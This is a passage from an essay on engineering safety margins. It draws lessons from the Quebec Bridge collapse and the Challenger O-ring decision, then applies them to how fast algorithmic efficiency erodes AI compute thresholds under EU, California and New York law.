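In the summer of 1907 the crew began extending the middle section of the span over the water, and the stress in the chords rose quickly. On 6 August an inspector, Norman McLure, reported that two ribs were out of line at a joint. For three weeks he, Cooper and Phoenix exchanged letters about how this had happened. Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, thought the ribs had been bent in the workshop. On 27 August McLure measured a chord in the anchor arm and found that its bend had grown by more than an inch in about a week.

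The foreman decided to stop work, but changed his mind overnight and carried on. The Quebec company's chief engineer let him, partly because he feared the men would leave for the season if work stopped. McLure took the train to New York to see Cooper, who telegraphed Phoenix on 29 August to add no more load. The message arrived at about a quarter past one. Szlapka had calculated that day that the lattice rivets were at their maximum permitted stress, but late in the afternoon he and Deans decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at almost that moment, and the whole southern half was down within about 15 seconds. According to Legion Magazine, 33 of the dead were Mohawk steelworkers from the Caughnawaga reserve near Montreal.

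### Whether the weight alone brought it down

The stresses on the day of the collapse are evidence against the idea that the underestimated weight caused it. The Royal Commission calculated from the real weight that the most heavily loaded members were at about 17,000 to 19,000 pounds per square inch, below the 21,000 Cooper permitted in ordinary use. The chord that had been bending carried only three-quarters of its specified maximum. If the bridge had weighed what Szlapka assumed, its chords would still have reached these stresses later, as the crew finished the span or when trains began to cross.

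Tests on model chords support the same conclusion. In November 1907 Phoenix built a one-third-scale copy of the failed chord and crushed it. The lattice rivets sheared at a gauge reading of about 26,850 pounds per square inch, though three engineers watching could not tell which part failed first. The gauge read high, and the model's rivets were relatively stronger than the real ones. After correcting for both, William Burr, the engineer in charge of the test, estimated that the real chord would have failed at about 19,000 pounds per square inch, close to the stress at which the bridge had failed.

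The commissioners then ordered a second model with twice as many lattice rivets and heavier lattice bars. It held until the same gauge read 37,000, and the ribs gave way before the lattice. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second model had two ribs and the first had four. But the model with the stronger lattice failed at a reading 38% higher, while the error in weight had made a difference of about 10%.

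The Royal Commission named the defective design of the lower chords as the cause of the collapse, and the latticing as their weakest part. It called the assumed weight a "grave error" that "tended to hasten the disaster", and found that this error would have been enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough. Still, correcting the weight while keeping the same latticing would probably only have delayed the collapse.

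The weight is still the more useful half of the story for anyone who sets a margin, because it shows how a margin can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Cooper chose a longer span and higher stresses, and people could object to either choice, as Douglas did. The factor fell from 1.33 to 1.21 without any such choice, because the bridge grew heavier while its members kept the sizes Szlapka had calculated for a lighter one. A fixed compute limit loses margin in much the same way when the same compute trains a more capable model. Cooper's only decision about the weight came in 1906, when he had to either accept the smaller margin or condemn an anchor arm that was already more than half built.

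## The Challenger O-rings and a claimed safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission traced the loss to the rubber seals in a joint of the right booster rocket, which had let hot gas through, in *The Cause of the Accident*, a chapter of its 1986 report to President Reagan. NASA and the company that built the boosters had known for years that gas was damaging these seals. They kept flying partly because a seal could apparently survive about three times as much damage as they had seen, which they called a safety factor of three. Unlike the engineers at Quebec, who had the right baseline but the wrong number for it, the shuttle managers used as their baseline damage that the design had never allowed.

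### What the O-rings were for

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster as a stack of steel segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap between them. Putty separated the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards, compressing the air behind it, which would press the first ring into the gap. The second ring was a backup.

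According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rubber O-rings, so the design allowed no erosion.

In 1977 Thiokol tested the joint by filling a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening mattered much. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. Many managers still counted the second ring as a backup.

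### Three times what?

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint, the kind that joins two motor segments. When erosion reappeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In its laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure, and in other tests a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

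The claim of three probably came from a flight in January 1985. Its erosion was 0.038 inches deep, according to the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written after the accident. But the same tests give very different factors, depending on the damage one divides by:

| Loss a ring survived in tests (inches) | Erosion compared with it (inches) | Factor |
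|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.038, the January 1985 flight | 3.3 |
| 0.125 | 0.053, the deepest found in a field joint | 2.4 |
| 0.095 | 0.090, the greatest predicted | 1.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.171, found in a nozzle joint in 1985 | 0.73 |

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that the factor was two and a half. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that Mulloy's own flight reviews had relied on the third row, a margin of about 5%.

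The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this way of calculating a safety factor in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. If a bridge is designed to carry a certain load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has failed to do what its designers intended. In Feynman's words, "there was no safety factor at all", even though the crack could have gone three times as deep. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so their erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

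The expected erosion was zero, so dividing by it could not give a safety factor. The managers instead calculated the factor from the erosion they had observed, and the observed erosion could rise whenever a shuttle returned with worse damage.

The tests showed that a badly cut ring could still seal, but a tolerance for damage is useful only if something limits the damage. Thiokol's prediction of 0.090 inches came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the fitted value. Twice the prediction is 0.180 inches, more than any ring had survived losing. The prediction also assumed that the ring had sealed. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint, where the booster meets its exhaust nozzle, never sealed, and it lost 0.171 inches.

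Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. Turbine blades in one fuel pump then cracked at 1,375 seconds. Halving that time would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150. Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine close to the limit, much as chipmakers later designed chips to fall just under an export limit.

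### The night before the launch

Thiokol's engineers expected the joints to be at about 31°F (−1 °C) at launch. The coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12 °C), and soot had blown past the first ring in two field joints. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to follow the metal as a joint opens. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring kept contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The factor of three did not account for this danger, because the tests on cut rings had been done at ordinary temperatures.

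On the evening of 27 January, the engineers put their case to NASA by telephone. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the argument from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Like the toxicologists' baselines, this was a value people had already tried. It was a lenient one, because the flight at 53°F had come back damaged and the coldest flight with undamaged field joints had been at 66°F.

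NASA's managers objected that soot had also appeared behind a ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. When asked to quantify his concern, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't.

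Thiokol asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation. They reasoned that the first ring could withstand three times the worst previous erosion, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening it had found itself trying to prove the motor would fail.

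### The flights missing from the graph

That night the engineers and managers looked at a graph of damage against temperature. It showed only the seven flights with damaged field joints, which were spread from 53°F to 75°F with no clear trend. People left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature, according to the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley in the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the best-known reanalysis. Cherry reprints that introduction in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note.

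The flights without O-ring damage contained most of the evidence that temperature mattered. Before Challenger the shuttle had flown 24 times, and NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing the cutoff between cold and warm has already seen the data.

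Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, which turns such counts into a probability at each temperature. Each flight had six field joints, so each gave six chances for a first ring to suffer damage. If p is the chance for one ring at temperature t, in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Fitting this model to the flight table in Simonoff (1999) gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. The estimated chance of damage to a given ring is about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. By that estimate, Challenger's managers should have expected damage to about five of the six primary O-rings.

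Damage is not yet disaster, because gas also has to get past the second ring. The statisticians put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at no less than 13% at 31°F, and no less than 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit worked through a similar calculation as an illustration. For one joint at 31°F, it multiplied the chance that the first ring erodes (0.95), the chance that gas then blows past it (0.292), the chance that the second ring also erodes (0.286), and an unknown chance q that the eroded second ring fails. The product is about 0.079q, so for six joints

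P = 1 − (1 − 0.079q)^6

If q is one in four, P is about 11%, with a 90% interval from 1% to 12%. The inputs are weak, because the figure of 0.286 comes from two cases out of seven, and q is a judgment, since no second ring had ever failed.

All these estimates also extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) shows how much the starting assumptions matter. It estimates an 87% chance of damage to at least one ring at 31°F if the analyst starts with an engineer's guess of 80%, and a 99% chance if the analyst starts with no opinion. Either figure was reason enough to delay the launch, and so was a 13% chance of losing the crew. Boisjoly had no such estimate, although NASA and Thiokol already had the data to calculate one.

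### Repeated success and schedule pressure

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage without anyone having to break a rule. Each time the rings came back damaged, they studied the damage, decided through the proper reviews that the risk was acceptable, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. After a safe flight, they treated that level of damage as normal and judged the next case against it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

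The record fits her account well. In 1984 the reviewers accepted erosion because the maximum they expected was slightly less than a ring had survived in laboratory tests. In early 1985, after gas got past the first ring in a field joint, Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable. When inspectors found the nozzle ring that had never sealed, and erosion of the second ring behind it, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying within the range of earlier experience.

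The other explanation is schedule pressure. Feynman thought that engineers could not meet the original safety criteria in time for scheduled launches, so people loosened the criteria, often with arguments that sounded logical. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission also found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

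NASA had called off the launch the day before because of crosswinds, which schedule pressure doesn't explain very well. Its managers would accept a delay when a written limit required one, but no written limit covered the temperature of the joints. Normalisation helps to explain why NASA still had no such limit after four years of damaged rings.

Normalisation explains the decision on the last night less well. A launch at 31°F was far outside anything people had become used to, and the engineers said so. Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Its managers reversed themselves after NASA, an important customer, objected. Lund's testimony suggests that this mattered, though Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Normalisation and customer pressure also overlap as explanations, since Vaughan counted pressure to keep flying as part of the culture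 in which the engineers made their judgments.

### Where to measure from, and who should judge

The first lesson is that engineers must measure a margin from what the design requires. The design required that the rings not erode at all, so the joint had no margin left when gas first eroded one in November 1981, however much rubber remained. For the same reason, an AI model that has set off a warning but has not yet done any harm is a poor baseline for measuring a margin.

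The second is that people who stand to lose from a delay should not be the only ones to judge how much margin remains. Thiokol depended on NASA's contract, and Marshall's managers had a launch schedule to keep. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the telephone conference. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they judge their own models against their own thresholds.

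Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The consultant's estimate may have been too high, because the shuttle flew 135 times without a loss caused by its main engines. But two of those flights ended in the loss of the shuttle from other causes. For the shuttle as a whole, management had also estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, while the working engineers had estimated about 1 in 100.

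An independent judge also needs to know what the engineers know. The senior officials who approved the launch were less involved in Thiokol's contract than anyone on the call that night, but nobody told them about the argument. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

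## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A compute threshold loses margin as training methods improve, even if the regulator measured from the right baseline. The factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year is the algorithmic efficiency gain, g. If a threshold starts with a margin of M, its margin after t years is M / g^t, and the danger point reaches the threshold after

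T = ln(M) / ln(g)

years. A tenfold margin therefore lasts about two years if g is 3, but less than seven months if g is 60. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates across that whole range.

### Two ways to measure the gain

The simpler method is to fit a line. A researcher chooses a capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index of test results, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. If the line falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP over a year, g is 10.

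This method assumes little about how compute turns into capability, but often only a handful of models lie on each line. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review he wrote for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. Grok 4's developer more likely used more compute than it needed.

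The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They then worked out b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the leading ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

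g = exp(Δb / k)

With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, g is about 6. This result depends heavily on k, and there was enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Depending on which family's k is used, g is 4, 5 or 20.

### What the studies found

The best-known estimate, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho also led. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study for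 its estimate that efficiency improves 2 to 6 times a year.

The original interval was probably too narrow. Epoch AI's later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate because of this assumption.

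In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the factor rose to 9. As a check, they also fitted lines in ten overlapping bands of capability, which gave factors from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They described this check as quite unreliable.

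Aaron Scher, lead author of the treaty proposal, got higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, with training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several tests. Scher then fitted a line for each level of the index. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while an average weighted towards the levels Scher trusted more was about 60-fold. One level gave about 30,000-fold, which shows why the median is safer. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

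Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated progress shared across the field from the skill of particular developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of between 3 and 4 a year.

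In the review for Epoch AI, Ho weighed most of this evidence and guessed that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho admits that this best guess might change from one day to the next. One reason for doubt is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs look fairly similar. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on a standard knowledge test, and from this Epoch AI calculates a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

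The estimates aren't independent, because Ho led two of the studies and the review, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. The estimates all put the gain at several-fold a year or more, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mertens and colleagues did, however, reach a similar conclusion with a different dataset.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from post-training, which the 2024 study left out. The studies with higher estimates include at least some of its benefits. Post-training has recently produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times more training compute. The switch to reasoning models happens only once. Spread over two years, it multiplies the annual gain by about 3, and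 a study covering only those years can't show whether anything similar will follow. Researchers also rarely know how much compute a developer used for post-training, and if they leave it out, the model looks more efficient than it was.

Much of the gain usually called algorithmic comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. That is well below most estimates from commercial models, perhaps because Patel and Han tested only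 pretraining and only public methods.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the measured gain even larger. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used for the larger model, which makes the method look extremely efficient.

Developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which would make test scores rise faster than useful ability. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing models' capability on benchmarks that leading companies report and on those they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, equal to between two and three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning to benchmarks probably inflates the estimates, but on this evidence it can't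 explain the gap between 3 and 60.

The most important difference for thresholds is between catching up and advancing the frontier. A developer catches up by using less compute to reach a capability that someone else has already reached, which is what Scher measured. Progress at the frontier is how much more compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody can observe that directly, because nobody trains a giant model with old methods to measure it. Catching up is probably faster, because the follower knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can often distil the leader's model, whereas a developer at the frontier has no more capable model to distil.

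Which rate applies depends on whether dangerous models already exist. If companies have already built them above the threshold, smaller developers can copy them, and the threshold loses margin at the catch-up rate. If nobody has built one, the frontier rate is a better guide. A ban that stopped the largest training runs before anyone built a dangerous model would therefore keep its margin longer, though developers could still distil any model built before the ban.

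The cost of using a model is a different measure from the compute needed for a given capability, because it can fall when chips get cheaper or when a company trains a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that, for open models on one science test, better software accounts for a fall by a factor of only 3.2 a year.

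### Do low thresholds lose margin more slowly?

Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and barely helps small models but helps large ones a great deal. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helps models of every size.

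Scaling laws show how this works. Suppose that a model's loss, above some floor, falls with compute C as C^(−α), and that a new method raises the exponent from α₀ to α₁. To match a model trained with C FLOP under the new method, a developer using the old one needs more compute by a factor of

K × C^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

where K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the new method saves the same factor K at every scale. If the new exponent is 10% larger, the saving doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. Researchers long believed that changes to a model's design could improve only the constant, but *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports design changes that also improve the exponent.

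Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of past progress was of this kind. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of 10. That leaves unexplained most of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

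They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the switch to Transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which developers adopted after 2022, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else cut it by 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The two largest changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

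At 10^16 FLOP, the same calculation gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about eight years. If this pattern held in the future, it would be a strong argument for low thresholds.

However, the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results by a factor of at least 10,000. They ran no experiments on training data and excluded post-training. Their result also concerns two changes, and the next large change may work differently.

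Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale has only a small effect on current estimates. Davidson asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could keep improving quickly with a fixed amount of compute. Developers who stay below a threshold face the same restriction, since they can't use larger runs either. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress over a year or less, during which their training runs grow only a few-fold.

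In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold in a year. If the company had used 10^25 FLOP again in 2026, its new methods would have matched what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. A tenfold margin lasts 1.9 years at the higher rate and 2.5 years at the lower one.

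Davidson and Gundlach et al. can both be right. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, so effects of scale could accumulate over that period, but they may be minor over a single year. However, Davidson doesn't know how companies measure their gains and asks them to publish the data.

If new methods save more compute in larger runs, the speed at which a safety margin shrinks depends on how much compute the dangerous capability takes, not on where the regulator sets the limit. A lower limit therefore doesn't automatically keep its margin for longer. Suppose a year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP and by a factor of 4 for one that takes 10^24. If the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, the margin shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 in the first year. It shrinks at the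 slower rate only once the compute needed for the dangerous capability has fallen most of the way to the limit.

Evidence also suggests that the compute needed for low levels of capability falls quickly. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models that reached a low score on their test, one that a model had already passed in January 2023. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold by early 2025, or at least 6-fold a year. When smaller developers were included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. These comparisons use only the most efficient models, some of which may be distilled or tuned to the test. At the frontier, by contrast, 80 to 90% of performance came from greater compute.

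A limit might also change research priorities. Most past progress favoured large runs, perhaps because developers expected to have more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a long-term limit might find methods that make better use of small runs. Better data may already help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han think a small model benefits from careful data filtering because it has little capacity to waste, while a large one can learn from almost anything.

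Other evidence suggests that the compute needed has fallen little for some skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, estimates from older models still fitted newer ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. The rate of decline may therefore depend on the skill as well as the scale, and nobody has measured it for the skills that worry regulators most, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

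A regulator should not assume that a low compute threshold will lose its safety margin slowly. The small scale of models near such a threshold probably slows the loss from some pretraining advances, but it does little to slow the loss from distillation or better data.

### How long a tenfold margin lasts

The table applies the formula for T to the main estimates.

| Gain per year | Source of the figure | A margin of 10 lasts | Margin after one year |
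|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining to 2023 | 3.1 years | 4.8 |
| 3 | The 2024 study, rounded | 2.1 years | 3.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 1.3 years | 1.7 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 1 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | about 9 months | 0.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | under 7 months | 0.17 |

Each factor of 10 in the starting margin adds the same number of months, so a margin of 100 lasts only twice as long as a margin of 10. The uncertainty in g matters just as much as the size of the margin. Over Epoch AI's 80% interval for g, from 2 to 50 times a year, a tenfold margin could last anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

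For a threshold below models already on the market, it is reasonable to plan for the compute needed for a given capability to fall tenfold a year, and to test whether the plan still works if it falls twentyfold. The lower estimates mostly cover pretraining alone, but developers below a threshold can also use post-training and distillation. At these rates, a tenfold margin lasts between nine months and a year. That time starts at the date of the danger-point estimate, which may be well before the law takes effect. If legislators rely on a year-old estimate, a tenfold yearly fall will have used up the whole margin before the first developer has to comply.

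The compute needed for a given capability may fall faster in future than it has so far, because AI may be speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the previous year, and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to expand the computing power it uses for experiments. In either case, a threshold on single training runs does little to slow the research, because developers can test many ideas in runs far below the threshold.

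Regulators can restore the margin by lowering the threshold as methods improve, but not indefinitely. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100, the data-centre chip from the earlier example, could perform about 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. If a model that dangerous took 10^26 FLOP to train today, one A100 could train it in a year after four years of tenfold annual efficiency gains, or after a little over eight years of threefold gains.

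## The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The European Union sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A developer who crosses either threshold has to test, document and report, but none of the three laws forbids crossing it. Both numbers date from late 2023 and haven't changed since, while the compute needed for a given capability has fallen several-fold a year.

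### The European presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge from outside, so the Act presumes it once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market (the "provider") must then test the model for dangers, reduce the ones it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide which models count as general-purpose (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

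A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP line, or of learning that it will cross it. According to the EU AI Act's recitals, providers should know this before training ends because they allocate the chips in advance. The Commission can therefore learn of a model during training, which provides some of the lead time a filter needs.

The provider can contest the presumption by submitting, along with its notification, arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to make that case, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

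The Commission can also add a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power affects how large the margin needs to be, because the Commission can still catch a dangerous model below the line.

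The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so its drafters foresaw that the threshold would become outdated. The Commission had not used this power by October 2026, when Rijo's guide still gave the threshold as 10^25.

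### Counting the FLOP

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training program works out how to correct it.

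The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. By the first method,

6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is just under the European line. Suppose the run took 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, at 40% utilisation. By the second method,

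10^4 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two methods agree to about 1%. But utilisation is a measured average, and if the true figure was 42%, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is over the 10^25 threshold.

The guidelines let the provider use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, so this developer could report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.26 × 10^25. If better methods bring a tenfold gain each year, they match the effect of a 30% increase in compute within six weeks. At a threefold gain, they do so in less than three months. A regulator who wants a reliable margin should therefore worry much more about the age of the threshold than about the error in the compute estimate.

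Developers can make larger mistakes by counting the wrong parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European line. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the line.

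The laws also differ in which compute they count. The European total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. A small model distilled from a very large one can therefore stay far below the threshold. California's definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, includes the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model.

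### Changing someone else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out that figure and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

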